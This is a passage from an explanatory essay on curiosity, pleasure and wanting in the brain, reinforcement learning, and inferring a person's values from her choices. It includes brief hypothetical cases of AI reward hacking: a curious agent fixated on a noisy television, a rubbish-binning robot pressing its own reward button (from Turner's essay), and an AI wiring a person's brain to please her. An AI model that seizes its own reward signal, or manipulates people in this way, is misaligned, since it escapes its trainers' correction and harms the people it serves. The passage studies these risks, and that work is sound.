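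Suppose a robot is exploring a maze that contains such a television, and its reward each round is the size of its prediction error. In the maze, its error starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1 as it learns the layout. In front of the television, its error stays at 0.5 because nobody can predict static. From the second round on, the television gives more reward than the maze, so a robot that maximises this reward will end up watching static.

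If we instead reward the robot for the *fall* in its error, it gets rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the maze. The television gives no reward, so the robot has no reason to watch it. Once the robot has learned the maze, it gets no reward there either, and it moves on.

Real machines do get distracted in this way, though not always completely. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which a curious agent could change the channel on a noisy television. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, but the agent sometimes still reached its goal.

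Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built an agent that earns a reward for learning progress. One part of the agent predicts what it will see next. A second part estimates what the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the present error, with both on a logarithmic scale. In noisy environments, this agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than rival designs and scored higher on Atari games. The rivals included methods that try to identify which uncertainty more data could remove. According to Hou and colleagues, such methods eventually stop watching the television, but waste a lot of time on it first.

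Noisy televisions can attract people too. In the monster experiment, participants told to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. Those who could do as they liked spent 23% there. The first group may have mistaken an impossible task for a very hard one, which is easy to do while still trying to learn it. The biologist could make the same mistake and spend ten years on measurements that turn out to be noise.

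Hsee and Ruan's button experiment shows even more clearly that learning progress can't fully explain human curiosity. After a few clicks on question marks, there was no pattern left to learn, but students kept clicking. This fits the older idea, which *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* attributes to Loewenstein, that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Each click closed a small gap without making the next sound any easier to predict.

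### Is a reward for learning the same as caring about truth?

Learning progress and truth usually go together in science. If the biologist's theory is false, new data will eventually contradict it, and he can make more progress by finding a better one. Schmidhuber describes Einstein's theory of gravity this way, as one that compressed the data further than Newton's. He also gives a practical reason to build curiosity into a machine, since a better explanation of the past helps it predict the future and solve other problems. On that reasoning, the designer values the machine's curiosity as a means to those ends.

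But a learner that cared only about progress would react strangely to the false discovery. Suppose the biologist's prediction error starts at 10. He adopts a theory that describes the contamination, though he thinks it describes the protein, and his error falls to 6. He has found a real regularity in his data, so he gets a reward of 4. Then a fresh batch of reagent arrives, the effect vanishes, and his error rises to 9. Finally he works out what happened and what the protein does, and his error falls to 2.

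If increases in error count against him, his total reward is 4 − 3 + 7 = 8. He would have earned the same 8 by going straight from 10 to 2, so his two years of believing something false only delayed the reward. If increases don't count, he earns 11. If we use absolute values, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend, he earns 14, so he does better by being misled. Their formula may still be a good guide to where a learner should look next. But someone who cares about the truth will be sorry to have been wrong for two years, even if he learned a great deal from the mistake.

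Reading the 1974 paper might teach the biologist in an hour what would take him three years in the laboratory. If he wanted only to learn as fast as possible, he should read it, and then probably give up research and spend his life with good textbooks. Some people would enjoy that. Those who stay in the laboratory seem to want to do the investigating themselves, or to find out something nobody knows, though a salary and a reputation may also keep them there.

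The biologist could also make plenty of learning progress in a detailed simulation with its own consistent chemistry, learning new laws every week, though none of them would be about the actual protein. Under Schmidhuber's theory, the only reason to prefer the actual protein is that knowing about it may be useful. He presents art and science as by-products of the wish to find or create data with new regularities. This may help to explain why puzzle games and research attract some of the same people, but it doesn't explain how research differs from puzzle games.

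People can also care about a single fact that helps them predict almost nothing else. A woman whose brother disappeared years ago may want to know whether he is alive, even though the answer may well make her unhappier than hope does. Part of her motive is probably relief from the uncertainty, which a hedonist can explain. But a convincing lie would give her the same relief, and many people in her position would be horrified at the thought of being told one.

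## Pleasure, wanting and reward in the brain

When someone turns down a pleasure, a hedonist can always say that accepting it felt worse than refusing at the moment of choice. Checking this requires measuring pleasure and desire separately instead of inferring both from the same choice. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have done this since the 1980s, mostly by observing rats' facial expressions.

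Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and grimace when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice react in much the same way. In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) use these reactions to measure *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives. They distinguish it from *wanting*, the motivation to get a reward, which shows in how fast an animal runs towards food, how hard it works for it or how much it eats.

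The facial reactions depend on the body's needs as well as the taste. Rats lick their lips more for sugar when they are hungry than when they are full. They gape at water saltier than the sea, but lick their lips at it if their bodies are short of salt. People's reports of how salt tastes change in the same way.

Still, a rat may lick its lips without feeling pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach think that people can have liking reactions without feeling pleasure, for example when something appears too briefly for them to notice. But reactions and feelings usually go together in people, so the rats' facial reactions are reasonable evidence about pleasure.

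### More wanting without more liking

In the 1980s most psychologists and neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and his colleagues thought so too, and regarded liking and wanting as two aspects of the same thing until their own experiments changed their minds.

Dopamine appears to affect how much animals and people want a reward more than how much they enjoy it. Researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the neurons in two of the brain's dopamine systems in rats, which left the animals with about 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. The rats' liking reactions to sweetness were as strong as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also give sweet tastes normal ratings. But animals seek food less when a drug blocks their dopamine.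 And when researchers suppressed dopamine in people taking drugs such as cocaine, the participants could want the drug less and still enjoy it as much.

Extra dopamine increases wanting but again does not change liking. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine run more eagerly towards a sweet reward and are harder to distract on the way, but they show no extra sign of enjoying it. Some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby. Berridge and Kringelbach note that these patients typically don't report intense pleasure.

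Addiction also fits the old theory badly. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive. Robinson and Berridge point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that if dopamine were pleasure, addicts should come to enjoy their drug more and might then need less of it, but nobody thinks this happens.

The most famous experiments on pleasure in the brain may not have measured pleasure either. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to switch on electrodes in their own brains, and Olds called the sites pleasure centres. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later stimulated one of these areas, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their facial reactions to sweet tastes showed no more liking and, if anything, more disgust.

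The current might still have felt pleasant, so it matters what human patients with electrodes reported. In the 1950s and 1960s, some psychiatric patients pressed the button almost continually. The philosopher Peter Carruthers discusses such cases in *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft that refers readers to a similar paper by Richard Holton and Berridge. He writes that later reviews found that patients showed little enjoyment and mostly felt an urge to press the button again. So an AI that tried to please the puzzle player by wiring one of these sites might leave her pressing a button all night without enjoying it.

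Some kinds of stimulation increase liking. When researchers inject an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's *nucleus accumbens*, a structure deep in the brain, the rat's liking reactions to sugar at least double. Injecting the same drug further back halves those reactions, but the rat wants to eat just as much as after the first injection. This second result is harder to dismiss than the electrode studies, because the researchers raised wanting and lowered liking at the same time.

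### Does dopamine affect pleasure after all?

An experiment with music suggests that dopamine helps to cause musical pleasure as well as wanting. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave people either levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or risperidone, which blocks it. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* reports that levodopa strengthened people's responses to music and risperidone weakened them. If dopamine affected only wanting, neither drug should have changed how much people enjoyed the music.

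Berridge and Kringelbach face a similar puzzle about cocaine, which raises dopamine and feels very good. They offer two explanations. Strong wanting can make everything seem more attractive, and people may mistake this for pleasure. Alternatively, the rise in dopamine may lead the brain to release its own opioids, which then cause real liking. Either explanation could also apply to music. If people do mistake wanting for pleasure, we should be less confident in a player's report that she kept going because it was fun.

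Music may also differ from sugar because much of the enjoyment comes from anticipation. Dopamine release in one part of the brain is linked mainly to looking forward to the music, and release in another part is linked to hearing it. Puzzles and experiments also involve a lot of anticipation, so the results for music may be a better guide to them than the results for sugar. Berridge and Kringelbach expect findings about food to apply to other pleasures because brain scans show that food, sex, music and friendship activate many of the same regions, but they admit that scans can miss small differences.

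Researchers also disagree about wanting. *Putting desire on a budget* describes research by Salamone and colleagues in which changing an animal's dopamine did not change which food it preferred when all the food was available without effort. Dopamine affected the animal's choice only if it had to work for the better food. A mouse with extra dopamine may therefore want sugar no more than other mice do, but be more willing to work for it. Similarly, a player who stays up until two might care no more about her puzzle than her neighbour does, but mind the effort less.

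### What Muehlhauser inferred

Luke Muehlhauser used this research in 2011 to argue that people desire more than pleasure. He began with a version of Nozick's machine, which he said most people refuse. Because people can be wrong about their own desires, he then turned to neuroscience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can measure wanting and liking separately.
2. They can raise or lower wanting without changing liking.
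3. If pleasure were all we wanted, wanting would rise and fall with it.
4. So we want some things besides pleasure.

Muehlhauser thinks people overlook the difference between wanting and liking because they usually enjoy getting what they want. The brain signals for the two also overlap, and some neurons carry both.

Rats can even want something they have never enjoyed. Muehlhauser cites an experiment by Tindell and colleagues (2009) in which rats had only ever found very strong salt unpleasant. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time. When the rats next encountered the salt and its cue, their brain activity showed that they wanted it before they had learned that it now tasted good.

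This is good evidence against the theory that animals want only what has pleased them before. But salt tastes good to a rat that is short of it, so the rats wanted something that would be pleasant. A hedonist can say that rats evolved to seek that pleasure without having to learn to.

The third step in Muehlhauser's argument is the weakest. A woman who works only for money may work harder after a strong coffee, but we wouldn't conclude that she wants something besides money. The coffee made her pursue the same goal more strongly. Extra dopamine might do the same to someone who wants only pleasure, or it might make him expect more pleasure than he will get.

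Carruthers gives examples that the hedonist can't explain so easily. Some addicts make elaborate plans to get a drug, although they don't expect to enjoy it and see nothing good about taking it, apart from relief from the urge. He also describes a milder case of his own. He takes breaks from writing to play solitaire, decides that this game will be the last, loses, and finds himself playing another. By then he may be bored, expects no enjoyment even from winning, and would happily go back to work. He concludes that the brain can set a new goal even when the person expects nothing good from reaching it.

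The puzzle player might carry on after the joy has gone because she values solving puzzles for its own sake, or because she is in the same state as Carruthers playing solitaire. In the second case, she will be annoyed with herself in the morning.

### A value or a malfunction?

Muehlhauser's evidence comes largely from cases involving toxins, mutations, electrodes and addictive drugs. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats wanting without liking as a departure from the norm that often involves illness or artificial interference with dopamine. If so, the extra wanting may tell us only how the system malfunctions, and not what the person values.

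Carruthers's extra games of solitaire suggest that healthy people also want things they neither like nor expect to like. But he considers these games a minor nuisance, so his wanting to play them is a malfunction, though a common one, and hardly shows that he values them.

A better test is whether people would want to keep the desire. We could test Yudkowsky's distaste for the pill in the same way, by offering to remove the distaste. A drug addict might well accept a harmless treatment for his craving, even while the craving was strong. If the biologist refused a treatment that would leave him just as content but no longer curious about what his protein does, he would be treating his curiosity as worth having, not just as an urge to relieve. Dopamine might drive both men equally hard, and a brain scan might not distinguish them.

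Muehlhauser's conclusion may well be true, but the rat experiments support it less than he thought. They mainly weaken one argument for hedonism, that pleasure must be behind all motivation because nothing else could make us act. An animal can pursue sugar hard without liking it any more than before. That doesn't show whether people value the activity, the result or something else.

### How a learner acquires values

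Neuroscientists also use the word "reward" for something that need be neither wanting nor liking. In *reinforcement learning*, the theory of how people, animals and machines learn by trial and error, reward is simply a number that tells the learner how well things are going. *Temporal-difference learning* is a standard method for estimating how much reward each situation will lead to. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives its central formula as

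δₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ) + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the learner's situation at time *t*, *R* is the reward it gets there, and *V* is its current estimate of all the reward from that point on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things go better than the learner expected and negative when they go worse. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate.

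Suppose the puzzle player's last crate is one push from its square. This position gives no reward, but the push leads to a solved level, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and let her correct each estimate by half the error.

| Attempt | Error when one push away | New value of being one push away | Error at the solved level | New value of the solved level |
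|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many attempts | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the second attempt, for example, the error when she is one push away is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The value of the solved level spreads back to the position before it, and in a longer puzzle it would keep spreading to earlier positions. Being one push away ends up worth 0.9, but all of that value is instrumental, like penicillin's, because the position never gives any reward itself.

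The formula doesn't mention pleasure. *R* could stand for a pleasant feeling, but also for food or points on a screen. There is some evidence linking prediction errors to mood, though. Gershman cites a gambling study by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's moment-to-moment well-being depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. That would explain why a level no longer cheers the player up once she has solved it twenty times.

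Many researchers think dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. Berridge and Kringelbach are doubtful, because some experiments suggest that animals can learn about rewards without dopamine. They also point out that researchers often keep the animals in a constant state, such as mild thirst. How much an animal wants a reward then depends only on what it has learned, so it is hard to tell whether dopamine tracks the wanting or the learning.

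The salt experiment shows that simple temporal-difference learning can fail to predict what an animal wants when its bodily state changes. Suppose strong salt gives a rat a reward of −1, so the value of a cue that comes just before it settles at −0.9. When the rat first runs short of salt, it has had no new reward to learn from, so the algorithm leaves the cue's value at −0.9. Yet the rats in the experiment wanted the salt at once. Berridge's theory is that the body's needs adjust the learned value.

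But rats don't always adjust so quickly. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then let some of them eat their fill and gave all of them the lever again, but pressing it no longer brought food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing brought food again, the full rats soon stopped, apparently because they learned that food is worth little on a full stomach. Animals seem to use both a kind of valuation that responds to their needs immediately and one that changes only after experience.

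### Innate signals

Temporal-difference learning explains how the position before the last push gets its value, but it assumes that the reward, *R*, has already been defined. In a machine, the designer defines it. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) compares a program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man with a person playing it. The program receives each gain in the score directly as reward, while the person only sees a number on the screen and has to care about it. In reinforcement learning theory, reward comes from the environment, but the world only gives us things to sense, and we have to work out their value ourselves. Juechems and Summerfield call this the *reward paradox*.

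One solution is that evolution has fixed the reward function. Sweetness, warmth and pain would count as good or bad from birth, and everything else would get its value by leading to them, just as a position one push from the solved level gets its value by leading to the solution. On this account, science and love are only means to such rewards. The biologist's brain would have learned to value understanding the protein because understanding had led to praise, a salary or a good dinner, even if he says he wants to understand it for its own sake.

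The account is less bleak if the innate set includes more than bodily needs. Rigoli finds good evidence for innate social and cognitive motives. Very young children in every culture researchers have studied seek closeness and cooperation with adults, and young children are often curious even when it brings them no other reward. If satisfying curiosity is rewarding from birth, the biologist's research needn't be a means of getting food. But the protein he studies would still be only a means of satisfying his curiosity, and an equally interesting protein would do as well. The same problem applies to love, since an innate need for company doesn't make any particular person irreplaceable.

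Rigoli relies on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) to argue that animals can also acquire new ends. Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats ill, so they stopped valuing it. Finally, the researchers gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, and the rats pressed it. Unlike the penicillin in Yudkowsky's example, the cue kept its value after the sugar had lost its own, so Rigoli concludes that the rats had come to value the cue for itself.

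The cue may instead have been worth 0.9 to the rats because it used to lead to sugar and they had not yet corrected the estimate. We could test this by showing them the cue many more times with nothing after it. If its value is only a leftover estimate, and they correct half the error each time, it should fall to 0.45, then 0.225, and on towards zero. If the cue has become part of the rats' reward function, they should keep working for it. People may have leftover estimates too. A biologist who started in science for the praise might continue for years after the praise stopped, either because he now values the work itself or because he hasn't fully corrected his estimate of what it will bring him.

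### Acquired goals

Juechems and Summerfield propose an account that turns the order around. People adopt a goal first, and getting closer to it is what counts as reward. They borrow the idea from theories of hunger and thirst, on which an animal compares its present state with a target, or *setpoint*. If *d*ₜ is the person's distance from their goals at time *t*, then

reward = *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁.

People usually have several goals at once, and the model combines them into a single distance. Suppose the biologist is four units short of understanding his protein and three units short of sleep. By the ordinary formula for distance, he is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from where he wants to be. One unit of progress on the protein would reduce this to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of sleep would give him only 0.53, so he stays in the laboratory. When he is one unit short of understanding the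 protein and still three units short of sleep, the last unit of progress would give him 0.16 and a unit of sleep 0.93, so he goes to bed.

In this model the biologist gets reward because he is getting closer to understanding, rather than pursuing understanding to get reward. Butler similarly argued that food pleases us because we are already hungry for it. The model also fits the way people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward.

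Some evidence suggests that the brain tracks distances like these. Juechems and colleagues asked people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one region at the front of the brain followed how much each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. But both animals were worth having only because they earned money, so the experiment is better evidence of how people keep goals in balance than of whether they value them for their own sake. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as eating another bite of dessert when already full.

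People can adopt a new goal in seconds. In an experiment reported in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, participants saw two abstract patterns before each picture, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal pattern. People learned from the patterns even though these had never led to food, money or points.

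Participants learned less well from goal patterns than from points, even when the goal pattern stayed the same throughout the round. Among the 54 people in the analysis, performance got worse as the number of different goal patterns in a round rose from one to four. Molinaro and Collins think this is because people have to hold a new goal in mind, which leaves less attention for learning. In a second experiment with 51 people, every round had the same number of goal images. Participants did better when they could identify the goals by a simple rule, such as "all the filled shapes", than when they had to remember each one. With practice, people may apply such a rule automatically and react to success without having to recall the goal.

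The experiments show that people can build a temporary reward function, as Nguyen's friends do when they start caring about green tokens. They don't show that anyone wants the pattern, or the token, for its own sake, apart from the game. The participants may have seen the goal pattern as a sign that they had got the answer right, and they may have wanted to be right in order to feel competent or to please the experimenters. Rigoli makes this point about instructed tasks in general, and prefers the word "end" to "goal" for that reason.

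### Where do the goals come from?

If people choose goals because reaching them would be rewarding, and reaching them is rewarding because they are goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem and suggest that some goals develop from simpler needs and others come from friends or advertising. But they say they don't know how people arrive at their goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

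Gershman tries to fill the gap. In his model, a learner chooses the goal from which it expects the largest total of prediction errors, with later errors counting for less. If *V* is the reward the learner would really get by pursuing a goal, and *V̂* is its present estimate, this total comes to

*U* = *V* − *V̂*.

A level the player has mastered might have *V* = 0.9 and *V̂* = 0.9, so *U* is 0 and she has no reason to play it again. A new level that is easier than it looks might have *V* = 0.6 and *V̂* = 0.2, so *U* is 0.4. An impossible level that she has slight hopes of beating might have *V* = 0 and *V̂* = 0.1, so *U* is −0.1. She therefore picks the new level, even though she would earn more reward on the old one. She can expect to beat her own expectations if she knows from experience that she usually does better at new puzzles than she first thinks she will.

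The model resembles learning-progress theories of curiosity, and it fits some odd findings about play. Chu and Schulz put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral of tape and dots on the floor. When they asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch the stickers, the children walked straight to the box. When they invited the children to play, most of them followed the spiral. Gershman suggests that children choose goals like this because the results are less predictable and teach them more about their own skills. Once they have chosen a goal, they pursue it efficiently. Adults choose such goals too, and Gershman gives the example of a man who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

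Gershman presents the model as unfinished. Nobody has yet shown that it works well with many possible goals or that it predicts which ones people choose. If the model is right, the player adopts the goal of solving a level because she expects to do better than she thought, so solving it could still be a means to pleasant surprises. If her brain calculates its prediction errors from what she believes, a simulation that made her falsely believe she had solved puzzle after puzzle would satisfy her as well as really solving them.

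The model does make constant bliss unattractive. If every situation gave the greatest possible reward, the player would soon expect it, her prediction errors would fall to zero, and she would have no reason to choose one goal over another. Gershman considers this an advantage because it makes the learner harder to fool. A hedonist might reply that constant bliss would still feel wonderful, whatever it did to the player's motivation.

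### Does reward become the goal?

Both accounts concern what reward is. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that a learner that gets reward usually won't come to want it. In his view, reward changes what a learner does without necessarily becoming the learner's goal.

His example is a man who goes for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in his brain, which then strengthens whichever thoughts led to the reward. Those thoughts were probably about his friends, the way to the pizza shop and the slice in front of him, so he is more likely to have similar thoughts next time. If he had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuits", his brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and he might have become someone who cares about reward itself. But reward can strengthen only the thoughts a person actually has, and people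 seldom think about their reward circuits.

Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to find and pick up rubbish. Later the robot may become clever enough to realise it could press the button itself. Turner thinks it would have little reason to do so, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin. He thinks people avoid wireheading for a similar reason. Someone who has learned to care about dogs can foresee that wireheading would make him stop looking after them.

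Mathematicians can prove that, under some conditions, a learning method will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs don't apply to real learners, which can't try everything. For example, cocaine may be extremely rewarding, but a person who has never taken it isn't compelled to seek it out.

The main objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should eventually produce learners that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution favoured animals that passed on their genes but didn't produce animals that care about doing so. He adds that if the robot gets reward only for binning rubbish, training favours an interest in binning rubbish exactly as much as an interest in reward.

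This answer works only while the robot gets its reward by tidying up. If it could sometimes reach the button during training, pressing it would bring more reward than tidying up, and training would favour pressing. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, he thinks, it will care about other things and leave the button alone. That is plausible, but it depends on which interests develop first, and he offers no experiment to show it.

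Turner later specified that the essay concerns *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a system's tendencies to act without making it plan ahead. People do plan, and someone who imagines several possible evenings and picks the one with the most predicted reward is aiming at reward. Turner's argument applies better to people whose plans are about friends, crates or proteins.

If Turner is right about people, the biologist may have come to care about proteins because of pleasure but now care about the proteins themselves. The innate account could then be right about the origin of his interest but wrong to call that interest a mere means. Turner still thinks that many people value reward weakly and some value it strongly, though he doubts that pleasure and prediction error are the same thing. He also expects that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza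 without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

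## Why observed choices do not show which value is at work

An AI that helps the puzzle player at home won't have recordings of her neurons. It will mostly have her choices, such as whether she opens the game after dinner or turns on the television. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the project of working out someone's reward function from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour:

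1. Describe the person's situation, including her options and what each one leads to.
2. List the reward functions she might have.
3. Choose a *behavioural model*, a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act.
4. Observe what she does, and favour the reward functions that made it likely.

The values we infer from people's choices depend heavily on our model of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three behavioural models that researchers use most. One assumes that people always take the best action, while the other two allow for some randomness. They think the real relationship is so complicated that any such model will be wrong to some degree. This may not matter if engineers only want a machine to copy a skilled demonstrator, but an AI that acts for the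 player has to get her values right.

### Two explanations of the same evenings

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose an evening with the game gives the player 8 units of pleasure and an evening of television gives her 5. On the pleasure view, the utility of each option is simply its pleasure. On the activity view, really playing is worth 3 and everything else is worth 0. The AI assumes that she chooses option A over option B with probability

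P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

She is equally likely to choose either option if they have the same utility, and more likely to choose the better one as the gap grows. The game's utility is higher by 3 on both views, so both predict that she will choose it on about 95% of evenings. If the AI initially considers the two views equally likely, it will still do so after observing her choices on a thousand evenings.

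I chose the numbers to match, but a real AI would tend to be in the same position. It wouldn't know how much she values playing, so it would have to estimate this from her choices. If she picked the game on 95% of evenings, its estimate would be 3.

Real evenings vary more than this, which makes the two views slightly easier to tell apart. If tonight's level is so dull that it gives only 5 units of pleasure, the probability of choosing the game falls to 0.5 on the pleasure view and stays at 0.953 on the activity view. But a dull level may also offer less to work out, which would lower its value on the activity view too.

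Suppose the AI offers her a pill that gives 10 units of pleasure. On the pleasure view, the game is 2 units worse than the pill, so she refuses with probability 0.119. On the activity view, the game is 3 units better, so she refuses with probability 0.953. If she refuses, the probability of the activity view rises from 50% to 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119), or about 89%, which is more than the AI would learn from a thousand ordinary evenings.

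But perhaps she cares only about pleasure and expects the pill to feel like 5, no better than television. She would then refuse it with probability 0.953, the same as on the activity view. The table shows the probability the AI should give each of the three hypotheses after one refusal, if it starts by treating them as equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Chooses the game over television | Refuses the pill | Probability after one refusal |
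|---|---|---|---|
| She values really playing | 0.953 | 0.953 | 47% |
| She values pleasure and expects the pill to feel like 5 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 47% |
| She values pleasure and expects the pill to feel like 10 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 6% |

If she keeps refusing the pill, the AI can soon rule out a pleasure-seeker who trusts it, but it can't tell a player who values playing from a pleasure-seeker who doubts the pill. Distrust was also a problem in the surveys about experience machines. If the pill really feels like 5, the doubter is right and the AI is mistaken.

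The AI could also be wrong about what she has turned down. Suppose the pill has been in her bathroom cabinet all year and she has never heard of it, but the AI assumes she knows it is there. It would then treat every evening of play as a refusal of the pill, and each one would make the activity view about eight times more likely relative to the well-informed pleasure view. Within a week the AI would be practically certain of the activity view. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

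### Separating values from mistakes

The tie in the table is one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases, bad habits and false beliefs. They assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation and understands her environment perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. It still has to work out which part of her behaviour comes from her values and which from her planner.

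If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. The player might value pleasure, or playing, or losing at puzzles, and open the game after dinner regardless. Acting cautiously does not protect the AI either, because whatever it does, the player might have a reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

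Nobody would take such a planner seriously, so a natural remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They assume a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as finding the largest number or reversing a sign take little code. Three absurd explanations of the player's behaviour then turn out to be among the simplest:

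- She values nothing, and just does what she does.
- She values doing exactly what she is doing at each moment, and chooses perfectly.
- She disvalues everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Every sensible explanation of a person's choices has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner picks the actions that score worst on it. So the AI can't use simplicity to tell whether she loves puzzles and is good at getting what she wants, or hates them and is terrible at getting what she wants.

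Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because the absurd explanations are already simple enough that favouring simplicity wouldn't rule them out.

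Simplicity doesn't obviously decide between the explanations in the table either. "She values really playing" is short, but so is "she expects artificial pleasures to be disappointing", which would also explain why she might refuse any other pill or machine.

People judge each other's motives all the time, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. They call these *normative assumptions* because they express beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can get them from observation alone. An AI might assume, for example, that people who have tried a pleasure several times are roughly right about how it feels. With enough evidence, it could then distinguish the player who values playing from the one who misjudges the pill.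 But a designer would have to build the assumption in, and a hedonist might choose a different one than Yudkowsky would.

### When the AI knows how she chooses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the AI an easier task. It assumes that the AI has the correct behavioural model and unlimited data, and that the person acts in a fixed environment with a finite number of states, all of which the AI can observe. If she chooses by a rule like the one in the example, where better options are more likely but never certain, the AI can learn a lot about her reward function, but some of it remains hidden.

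The AI cannot learn from her behaviour what the reward is in situations she can never reach. Until someone invents the pill, the AI could assign it any value without contradicting what it has observed. Skalse and colleagues note that if the AI later acts in an environment with very different possibilities, its beliefs about those possibilities will depend mostly on the built-in biases of its learning method.

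Even in situations she does reach, her choices may show only the *average* reward over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose an evening on a hard level is equally likely to end with the level solved or with her still stuck, and is worth 3 to her on average. She might get 6 from solving it and 0 from being stuck, or the reverse. Her choices would be the same either way. If the AI then found a way to guarantee that she solved every level, the evening would be worth 6 to her in the first case and 0 in the second.

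Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment than in the original one, the reward that the AI expects from that action could be almost anything. The proof assumes that reward can depend on how an action turns out, which seems right for anyone who cares about winning. If reward depended only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity would disappear.

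Skalse and Abate extend the problem to cases where the AI is wrong about people's beliefs. If the AI assumes that the player expects 10 units of pleasure from the pill when she expects 5, it has the wrong model of what she thinks her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of behavioural models, even a tiny error of this kind can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. On their scale, where the largest possible error is 1, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

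These results concern the worst case. They show that some reward functions would mislead the AI badly, but not that a typical player's would. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors but that a better one reduced them, so it is still worth trying to model people more accurately.

The AI may also be unable to tell when the player gets her reward. Suppose she gets 1 for solving a level and nothing for reaching the position one push from the solution, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. A second player discounts later rewards in the same way, but she gets 0.9 for reaching that position and nothing for solving the level. She also loses 0.1 for each step she waits there and 1 if she backs out. The two players will behave identically. For both, reaching the position and then solving the level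 is worth 0.9 in total, counted from the move that reaches the position.

So even with the correct behavioural model and unlimited data, the AI can't tell whether she cares about solving the level or about nearly solving it. This does no harm if the AI only helps her in the same environment, because both reward functions recommend the same actions. But this depends on the penalties for waiting and backing out. An AI that learned the reward for nearly solving a level without those penalties would keep her one push away from solving it.

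### Taking a means for an end

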